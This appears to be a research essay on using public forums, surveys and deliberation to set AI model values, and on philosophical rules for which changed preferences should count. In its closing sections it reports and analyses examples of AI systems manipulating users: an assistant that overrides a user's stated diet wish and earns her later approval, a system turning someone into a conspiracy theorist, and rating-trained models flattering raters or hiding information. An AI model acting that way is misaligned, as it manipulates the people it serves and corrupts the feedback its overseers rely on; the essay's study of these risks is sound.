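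Many of the criteria conflict, so the researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favoured both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that does not scold the manager. The short version includes neither. Under its criteria, the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men.

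For this dataset, a language model and human reviewers settled conflicts, such as whether a chatbot should moralise, by deciding which criteria to keep. Members of a small group could have discussed that question and perhaps found a way for the chatbot to object without scolding.

The method of scoring responses on the full version involves another debatable choice. Each criterion has a weight of

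average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average has a weight of 10, which is 5 times the fourth root of 16. A criterion that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 also has a weight of 10, even though no other participant saw it. In a discussion, the other 16 would at least have heard that person's idea.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores better predicted the group's combined ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. They predicted the choices of the 297 newcomers about as well as those of the 685 people who had taken part in the original survey. Individual judgments made without discussion can therefore help predict what people outside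 the sample want.

The survey could easily have asked participants to rank the four responses again after rating the criteria, to test whether thinking about reasons changed their preferences. Those who returned for the second study ranked a different set of responses, so their answers do not provide this comparison.

### What the companies did next

Public input has had some influence on Claude. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights, taken from Collective Constitutional AI, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, however, the company published a new constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as setting out Anthropic's own "vision for Claude's values and behavior".

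Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and colleagues wrote or revised other parts. Several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. The acknowledgements name 16 outside commenters, including legal scholars, AI researchers and Catholic clergy, but mention no public survey or forum.

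The new format also makes it harder to use the results of a vote. Huang and colleagues could turn a popular statement into a line of the constitution because the constitution was a list. The 2026 document runs to more than 80 pages and is generally meant to cultivate judgment rather than lay down strict rules, so much of it explains how Claude should weigh one consideration against another. A vote for respect doesn't show how much honesty people would give up for it. Deliberation would suit this kind of document better than Polis does, because it produces reasons and trade-offs.

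Anthropic has since held conversations with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic says it hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution, among other things. One session has already led to an experiment. After scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. In some versions of the experiment, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

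This is a rare case in which a discussion with outsiders led to a measured change in a model's behaviour. But the outsiders supplied an idea about how to train a model, as a consultant might, and were not a sample of the public deciding how Claude should behave.

In March 2026 Anthropic also published the results of interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about what they want from AI and what they fear. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the research team uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour and to design tests and products. The interviews reached far more people than any forum has, but all of them were Claude users who had accepted an invitation, and they did not discuss the questions with one another.

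OpenAI's survey led to CoVal and to the promised changes to the Model Spec. Hitzig and colleagues propose using CoVal's scores to diagnose where a model's behaviour departs from what participants wanted. They stress that a higher score isn't always better, because participants' criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. OpenAI therefore still has to decide when the public's criteria should count.

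### Reflecting without a group

People can also think a question through on their own, which removes any pressure from other participants. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully, and the other nine judged what a self-driving car should do when any choice would harm someone.

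Each participant commented on a few examples. A language model then generated a list of the features that likely mattered to that person, along with others to consider, and the participant was invited to respond. The next question was about the example with the highest model uncertainty. The model then used the whole conversation to predict the person's verdicts on new scenarios. The researchers compared these predictions with those of the same kind of system without the reflective dialogue.

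| | With the reflective dialogue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect in the game | 68% | 59% |
| Car dilemmas | 65% | 53% |

Blair and colleagues compared a model that had access to a participant's reflections with one that did not. Every participant went through the dialogue before giving the verdicts that the systems had to predict, so the study had no comparison group of people who had not reflected.

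The dialogue may have produced the gain by helping people put existing values into words, as the researchers believe, but it may also have changed those values. Several participants reconsidered what they meant by respect after seeing the model's suggestions. If the model suggests that collecting rubbish is respectful and the participant adopts the idea, a system given the conversation will be better at predicting that participant's later verdicts. Collecting some verdicts before the dialogue would have helped separate the two explanations.

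Reflection was also not always the most accurate method. In the car dilemmas, a conventional model trained on 30 of a participant's own verdicts was 79% accurate. In the game, where participants disagreed more about what was respectful, this approach was only 59% accurate. The reflective system used no more than six examples per person, so it is best suited to cases where people differ a great deal and have little time to label examples.

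*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes building a "moral graph", in which each entry consists of a situation, a value, and a second value that people consider wiser in that situation. For example, if a user is grieving for a parent, the first value might be cheering them up, and the wiser one might be helping them talk about the loss.

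Most surveys measure only how many people hold a view. A moral graph also records whether people regard a change from one value to another as an improvement, which is much closer to what a developer needs to know about deliberation. But because it compares only values, it can't show that the values people judged wiser make a better model. Researchers would also have to compare a model trained on those values with one trained on the values people named first.

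*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and many co-authors, takes the idea further. They want to distinguish changes of value that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. They point out that a ranking can't do this, because someone who puts career before relationships gives the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. A before-and-after survey has the same limitation. Their test is whether people would endorse the change after further reflection and deliberation, so it can't reassure anyone who thinks deliberation is itself the source of the pressure. They describe the models of value they favour as "still mostly theoretical".

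### The experiment that is missing

A brief search found no study that trained or evaluated models on the same people's views from before and after deliberation. The closest is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which studied training the people who give feedback. The researchers taught some people a particular way of judging short clips of a delivery task, then had them choose the better clip in each of 50 pairs. A control group judged the same pairs without the lesson. When people were taught to judge a clip by how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour, the system trained on their choices performed near-optimally more often.

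What people learn before giving feedback can therefore affect what a machine learns from them. But researchers can measure the result of a delivery task against a best solution, and there is no best solution for how a chatbot should respond to a user who wants a romance with it.

A direct test of deliberation would need the same people, the same questions and two models.

1. Researchers recruit a representative sample and randomly assign some people to a forum and the rest to a control group. Everyone votes on proposed rules and ranks responses to the same prompts.
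2. After the forum, both groups do all of this again.
3. Staff who don't know which answers came first turn each set of answers into a constitution, following a procedure fixed in advance.
4. The researchers train one model on the participants' initial views and another on their considered views, keeping everything else the same. They repeat the training several times to see how much the models vary by chance.
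5. Judges compare the models' responses without knowing which model produced them. Some judges took part in the forum, and others did not deliberate at all.

Researchers could make another pair of models from the control group's two sets of answers. If those models differed from each other as much as the pair made from the participants' answers, answering the questions a second time would be enough to explain the difference.

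The procedure for writing the constitutions could hide a change in people's views. Under the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI, a rule whose support rose from 84% to 86% in both groups would be included in the constitution, but one whose support rose from 50% to 70% would not. The experiment should therefore use a method that reflects how many people support a rule, and questions on which views are likely to change. How often a chatbot should say that it is a bot would be a good choice, because support for constant reminders fell so much among Meta's American participants.

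The choice of judges matters just as much. People who compare two responses in a few seconds are giving initial views, so they may favour the model built on initial views. Judges from the forum may favour the model built on deliberated views because they share the assumptions behind it, including any slant in the briefing. Adding judges who had deliberated at a separate forum with different organisers would help. Some of the judges who had not deliberated could also read a summary of the arguments first.

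| Who prefers the model built on considered views | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Forum participants and people who did not deliberate | Deliberation produced rules that suit other people too |
| Forum participants only | The forum changed what its participants wanted, but not in a direction others share |
| Forum participants, and others once they have read the arguments | The rules are acceptable to people who know the reasons for them |
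| Nobody | The views changed too little, or the change did not reach the model |

An 80% chance of detecting a 55% to 45% preference requires about 780 independent judgments from each kind of judge. Huang and colleagues collected 500 for each pair of models, enough to reliably detect only a preference of about 56% or more. The researchers should also measure some consequences directly, such as how many users mistake the chatbot for a person, because people can prefer a response that misleads them.

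Researchers could run a cheaper version without any training by giving each constitution to an existing model as instructions and comparing the responses. They could also have forum participants write CoVal-style criteria before and after deliberating, and check which set better predicts the choices of people who did not take part. They could add either test to a forum that is already planned.

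## Rules for deciding which changed views count

A developer who surveys people before and after a forum has two sets of answers and needs a reason to follow one of them. Philosophers have long worked on a smaller version of this problem. They ask when a single person's desires are a good guide to what is good for them, given that people often want things by mistake.

### What someone would want if fully informed

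In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable frame of mind. His version of utilitarianism counted only true preferences and excluded antisocial ones, such as sadism and envy, even if they were well informed.

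The philosopher Richard Brandt came closer to describing a procedure in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. Only facts and logic may influence the person, not the prestige of whoever presents the facts, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced moods. A deliberative poll falls well short of this standard, because participants hear from prestigious experts and tell one another what is fair.

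In 1986, Peter Railton added a step by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. The two should not always want the same things, because only the actual person still needs advice. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make matters worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

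Supporters of deliberative polls appeal to much the same ideal when they say a forum brings people closer to the views they would hold after unlimited reflection. But Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton asked what one person should want. Even if every chatbot user had settled, fully informed preferences, those preferences could conflict, and a developer would still have to choose between them.

### Which facts, and who is judging them

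The same fact can affect people differently depending on how they picture it, as Velleman (1988) argued against Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. Suppose that one user in twenty forgets that a chatbot is a machine. A briefing could give the percentage or tell the story of a widower who realised his mistake after a month. Both are accurate, but the story will probably win more support for constant reminders that the chatbot is a machine. If no presentation is the correct one, there may be no single answer to what a person would want if fully informed.

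Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. A description can't convey what some lives are like, so the informed self would have to experience them. But living one life changes how the next one feels. The informed self could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but someone who suddenly remembered dozens of lives might not weigh them sensibly. They might even see an ordinary life the way most people see life after severe brain damage, which would make them a poor adviser.

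Connie Rosati, as summarised in a review by Norlin (1995), objects that a person's informed self may be very different from the actual person. To understand how much a blunt person hurts their friends, for example, their informed self needs empathy that the blunt person may lack. The blunt person may then have no reason to care what the informed self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it merely because an imaginary self loves it. Rosati also doubts that such an informed self could exist. Anyone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity would have to be so changeable that they had no personality on which to base a preference for either.

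Norlin replies that Rosati shows only how hard it is to imagine the adviser. The objections are also weaker against a more modest account, which says that people's good depends on what they would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Rosati also argues that the account ties people to their present motives even when their ideals conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting the ideals among the motives.

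A weekend forum fits Norlin's modest account fairly well, since participants learn what ordinary people can learn in two days and remain recognisably themselves. But to people who didn't attend, the participants are strangers in Rosati's sense. A condition from Shemmer's (2011) *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* could help here. On Shemmer's reading of Railton, an informed self can't reasonably want the actual person to adopt a desire if the only ground for it is a change that the informed self cannot publicly justify. Applied to a forum, this means that a change of mind carries weight with outsiders only as far as participants can explain it to them. The Japanese participants who turned against private pension accounts could point to investment risk, but someone who merely came to feel more relaxed about chatbot romance would have no reason to give outsiders.

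### Laundering preferences

A well-informed preference can still be objectionable. A theory that counts only how far people get what they want can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from that of indulging a sadist. Theorists usually respond by protecting the victims with rights. Goodin (*Laundering preferences*, 1995; first published 1986) argues that this gives up on preferences too soon, and that theorists should first try to "launder" them. He says this seems hopeless only because theorists usually treat a preference as a bare ranking and ignore what lies behind it.

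Two people might both want a chatbot that never mentions being a bot, one because the reminders are irritating and the other to deceive an elderly relative. A survey would record the same answer for both. At a forum, they would have to give their reasons in front of others, so organisers who kept a record of what people said could tell the two apart.

Edelman and colleagues object that laundering relies on standards that can't be derived from preferences, such as what counts as full information. They would rather ask whether a new value improves on the old one, either by correcting an error or omission or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should win. A participant who moves from "remind users in every reply" to "remind users whenever they might be misled" has made this kind of improvement, because the new rule respects honesty and also explains why constant reminders seem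 excessive. Another participant might give the same answers before and after, but have given up on constant reminders because the group was tired of the subject, which would not be an improvement of this kind.

### Changing an answer without a forum

People also give different answers when nobody has tried to inform or persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each person had up to five sessions of 60 choices, spread over at most two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed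 at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and were least consistent on the choices they found hardest. Two randomly picked answers from the same person to the same case would differ more often than that. For example, someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will contradict themselves in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

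Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person seemed to weigh the patients' features the same way each time. They divided people by how stable their answers and these models were, then trained several kinds of AI model to predict the choices. Error rates were between 5 and 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can correctly predict both answers of someone who answers the same question in two ways. But predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed, clearly so for models trained on three of the four sessions. Random slips alone would not make predictions worse over time, so some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

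Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it reflects better reasoning or new values, for example after more exposure to the problem and more reflection. AI systems should follow such changes and ignore arbitrary ones, which come from tiredness, lapses of attention or cognitive bias. The two kinds are hard to tell apart. The participants whose answers were most stable came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired and simplified the task to save effort. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that future studies should collect people's reasons.

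Random switching mostly cancels out in a group's average, so it can't explain why support for constant reminders fell so far among Meta's American participants. But it makes the number of people who switched a poor measure of how much they deliberated. Organisers could estimate how much random switching and regression to the mean to expect by asking the same questions twice before a forum begins.

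### First answers or last answers

A developer can choose from at least seven rules. The simplest is to use people's initial views. The best argument for this rule is that no organiser produced those views and most of the public still holds them, so nobody can accuse the developer of engineering the answer it wanted. The rule fails when people don't know what they are being asked about, as when some Cincinnati residents gave opinions on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist.

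Using considered views avoids that mistake. Participants have heard the objections to their position, so they know what they are rejecting, while someone answering a survey in seconds often doesn't. But under this rule, every change at an event counts, whatever caused it. In the Geneva experiment on voting rights for foreigners, opinions moved most in the groups that learned least. A developer following the rule would have treated that shift as the students' better judgement.

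Four other rules accept a change only if it passes a test. Each needs a default view to use when a change fails, and the obvious choice is the person's initial view. A strict test therefore protects people from a slanted forum but also keeps more of their original misunderstandings.

### Testing the change

The first test is whether participants' views changed more than the control group's. Few tests better show whether the forum had any effect, and the organisers can specify the calculation before anyone knows the result.

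Comparing participants with a control group is a better test of whether the forum changed a view than of whether the view deserves a developer's attention. Suppose that, between the two surveys, a chatbot company leaks thousands of private conversations, and participants and controls turn against stored conversations by the same amount. The difference in differences is zero, so the developer would discard the change under this rule and rely on views from before the leak, even though the leak gave people an excellent reason to change their minds.

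A stricter test is whether the change recurs with different facilitators, materials and groups. This is the best available answer to Velleman's objection. If two fair briefings that present the facts differently lead people to the same view, that view doesn't depend on one way of telling the story. Organisers can test briefings and facilitators together without doubling the number of participants. With 780 people, they could give each of two briefings to half the participants, then split each half evenly between two styles of facilitation. Each briefing and each style would then have 390 participants, the same number as in a test of the briefings alone.

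Recurrence fails as a test when every version shares the same slant. Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbots and deliberative polls influenced people in similar ways, and that this similarity held within political parties and among people with similar initial attitudes. But a slant common to the chatbots and the briefings could also produce that result. The test can also reject a change people had good reason to make, if only one briefing mentioned a decisive fact.

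### Asking people later

Another rule is to count a changed view only if participants endorse the change some time later. By then they are away from the group and the hosts, so anyone who gave in to pressure has had a chance to return to their old opinion. They may also have used a product that reflects the new view. Letting participants judge their own change of mind also respects them.

The same process may have shaped both a person's changed view and the standard by which they judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her does, so it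 helps her order fast food. Alice ends up content and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified when she made the original request. Her later approval can't show that the influence was acceptable, because the purpose of the influence was to produce that approval.

A forum can create the same circular reasoning without bad intent. If the briefing teaches participants that convenience is the main thing at stake with chatbots, they will judge their new views by convenience and find them sensible. Waiting a year won't change that judgment if they still judge by convenience.

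Organisers could reduce the circularity by asking participants beforehand what should change their minds, since the forum can't have shaped those answers. A participant might say that new facts should change their mind but the mood of the group should not. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should include such preferences about how one's preferences change, since these could capture what makes influence legitimate. The standards participants set beforehand may still be bad, and participants who have learned a great deal could reasonably want to revise them.

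Later endorsement has a second problem, which arises even without manipulation. Suppose that a company gives half its users constant reminders and the other half a single notice, and that after a year each half prefers the rule it is used to. Judged by later endorsement, each rule is then better than the other. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers such cases for whole lives and concludes that a life's value depends on how people feel about it while they are leading it, not on their preferences between lives. Similarly, instead of asking users which rule they prefer, a developer would ask each half how well its own rule is working, including how often they have mistaken the chatbot for a person.

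### Separating facts from values

Some changes of mind follow directly from a corrected mistake. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a robot without consciousness, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. Hardly anyone would say Alfred should stick to his initial view. This is the best argument for accepting changes that follow corrected facts while treating shifts in basic values separately. Outsiders can check a fact for themselves without trusting the participants' judgement.

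In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make a similar distinction for AI systems. A system should not increase users' factual errors on matters that shape their preferences, and it may help correct those errors where the evidence is reliable. Moral disagreements do not count as errors. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about their education could be based on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changed the preferences.

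Organisers can test whether a fact explains a shift in views by giving it to people who do not attend the forum. If their views move as far as the participants' did, the fact alone is probably enough to cause the shift. Comparing participants who learned the fact with those who didn't is a weaker test, because those who learned it may have paid more attention and may also differ in other ways.

The rule is hard to apply when a fact matters only because of a value. Two people may learn that a chatbot stores their conversations, and one may object while the other is pleased that it will remember what they said. The rule also fails when a change in basic values is plainly an improvement. Edelman and colleagues give the example of societies that came to reject slavery. Many people already knew the relevant facts, so a rule that counted only changes caused by corrected facts would have excluded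 their change of view. Treating changes in values separately therefore can't mean rejecting them. Under a reasonable version of the rule, participants would publish their reasons for a change in values and put those reasons to a wider public before anyone acts on it.

### Leaving the choice to an accountable body

Under the last rule, organisers publish the distributions of answers from before and after deliberation, and a body accountable to the people affected decides what to do with them, without a formula. Nobody has to settle what a fully informed person would want, and the people who kept their initial view remain visible in the result. The rule is also consistent with Lafont's point that participants have no authority over everyone else, since the authority comes from the deciding body.

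This rule fails when the body is free to pick the distribution that suits it. A company could cite the initial answers, which were close to evenly divided in most countries, if it wanted to use stored conversations, or the considered answers if it wanted fewer reminders. Hewitt and colleagues think a chatbot's departure from the polls may be especially concerning if it benefits the company that made the model, and the same suspicion is reasonable when a company chooses between two sets of answers. A regulator or an elected committee has less to gain, but elected politicians have an incentive to follow initial views because those are the views people vote on. Before the forum, the body could commit to giving one distribution priority and explaining any departure in public, but it would then have to choose one of the other rules, at least provisionally.

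### Three results under seven rules

The table applies each rule to Meta's 2023 forum. It shows what a developer following that rule would conclude about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot, whether it may use past conversations without informing the user, and whether people may use AI in their relationships without the other person knowing.

| Rule | Bot disclosure (United States) | Past conversations, user not informed (four countries) | Hidden AI help in relationships (Germany) |
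|---|---|---|---|
| Initial views | Remind users in every reply | Near the midpoint, except in Germany, which was opposed | The other person should know |
| Considered views | One notice at registration | Opposed in all four | The other person should know |
| Larger change than the control group's | Accept a shift to rarer reminders | Accept the fall in support in three countries | Accept a shift towards hidden help |
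| Recurs under other conditions | Not tested | Partly passed | Not tested |
| Endorsed later | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Follows corrected facts | Mostly a trade-off | Possibly | Mostly a question of values |
| Accountable body decides | Either, or a compromise | Probably opposed | The other person should know |

The rules disagree most about bot disclosure, where following people's initial views would lead to a different product than following their considered views. The comparison between participants and the control group supports reminding users less often that they are talking to a bot, but it doesn't show how often to remind them. The median participant chose periodic reminders in both surveys, so an accountable body could adopt them without deciding which set of answers was better.

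The proposal to use past conversations is the easiest case. After deliberation, average support was below the midpoint of the 0-to-10 scale in every country. It is also below the midpoint if a developer adds only the forum's estimated effect to participants' initial averages, which gives 3.9 in Brazil and about 4.5 in Spain and the United States. Support fell even though the proposal promised "the best user experience". The result recurred across countries and, roughly, in the 2024 forum. But Stanford's lab and Meta were involved every time, so nobody has yet tested it with an independent organiser and a different briefing.

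It is harder to say whether corrected facts explain the fall, because the published results do not link participants' quiz answers to their views on this proposal. Many participants were learning how chatbots work, and some may have discovered that companies can keep what users type. A developer could still reject the practice under six of the seven rules in every country. The remaining rule, which uses initial views, also allows rejection except in three countries, where those views were too evenly divided to settle the question.

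The control-group rule produces its strangest result in the German finding on hidden help. Applied literally, it would have a developer accept a shift towards hidden help that participants did not make, because most of the effect came from a change in the control group's views. This makes no practical difference here, since adding the whole effect to the participants' initial average gives 3.6, still well on the side of telling the other person. It would matter on a question where opinion started near the midpoint. A developer should always check which group moved before applying the rule.

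The wording of this question also limits what we can learn from the answers under any rule. In the English version, which Hewitt and colleagues reprint, respondents placed themselves between two positions: that people may use chatbots in this way even if the other person does not know, and that they may do so only if the other person knows. The scale had no position for someone who wanted no AI in relationships at all. Respondents also did not have to say why they favoured secrecy, which Goodin's approach would make the main question. A shy person who wants help with spelling and a fraudster courting several people at once could give the same answer, and a developer has reason to discount the fraudster's preference no matter how many forums it survives.

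### When an AI can change the views it follows

A deliberative forum ends after a weekend, and its briefing does not adapt to produce a particular result. An AI system that learns from people's reactions can keep influencing them and learn which kinds of influence are rewarded. The developer's rule for counting changed views then becomes part of what the system is trained to achieve.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them, he would score each at +100. Three exposures total −300 by his present scores and +300 by his later ones. Doing nothing scores zero, so whether exposing him is better depends on which scores count.

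| Whose scores count | First exposure | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Given the same facts about Bob, the rule for counting his scores determines whether and when a system converts him. A system that counts his scores at the start does not convert him. One that counts his scores at each moment will convert him if it has at least three steps to make up the initial loss. One that counts his scores at the end will convert him immediately.

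Counting initial views looks safest in this case, but it fails in others. If Bob already believes the theories when training begins, the same rule makes the system keep him believing them and draw him back if he starts to doubt. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an AI assistant pushes a man into becoming a poet because that is his greatest ambition at the start, and he hates the life.

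The paper compares eight objectives for such a system. Several closely match the rules for forums.

| Objective | Closest rule for a forum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the person's initial preferences | Use initial views | Can lock in an early mistake |
| Satisfy the preferences they end up with | Use considered views, or wait for later endorsement | Rewards any influence that wins approval |
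| Satisfy the preferences they would have developed without the AI | Take the control group as the baseline | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Satisfy one privileged set of preferences | Use fully informed preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Act only if every possible version of the person prefers it to inaction | None of the seven | Often permits nothing at all |

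The other three objectives use the person's preferences at each moment. One adds no limit, one bans influencing those preferences, and one looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the second objective, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can get high ratings by flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

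The cautious objective is more useful for a written rule than for an AI assistant. Suppose an American participant wanted a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI in every reply, but after the forum wanted only a single notice. Both before and after the forum, the participant would prefer a single notice to no disclosure. A developer could therefore adopt a single notice as a minimum without deciding which view was right, though it would still have to decide whether to require more.

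Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose five constraints on that influence. First, a system should not bring a person's short-term wants into lasting conflict with their deeper values. Second, the person should be able to look back from their final standpoint and endorse the whole course of events. Third, the system should limit how far and how fast it changes their preferences. The fourth is the constraint on factual errors. Fifth, a system that is unsure what someone wants should keep their options open.

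The limit on influence uses a calculation much like a difference in differences. At each step, it compares the preferences people would be expected to have with the system to those they would have under some baseline. The gap at any single step may not exceed a maximum, and the total must stay below a set budget. A large difference from the control group is a reason to take changed views in a forum seriously, whereas a large difference from the baseline is a reason to stop an AI system that Kanwal and Tran would regulate. Both responses can be sensible, because forum organisers are supposed to present both sides and then leave people alone, while the company behind a commercial chatbot may benefit from the views its users end up with.

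Their second constraint is circular in the same way as any test of later endorsement, since the person judges from a standpoint that the system has helped to create. The limit on influence reduces this problem, because a system that can change people only slightly can't easily bring them to endorse any view at all. How well this works depends on the budget and the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They note that "no intervention" is a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that a teaching system might be better compared with a human tutor.

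Forums will face these problems too as language models do more of the facilitating. A company might train a model facilitator on participants' ratings of the event, or on whether they still agree with the outcome a month later. Both seem reasonable measures of quality, but training on either would reward the facilitator for steering people towards views they find comfortable. Organisers who plan to use later endorsement as evidence should therefore keep it out of the facilitator's training.
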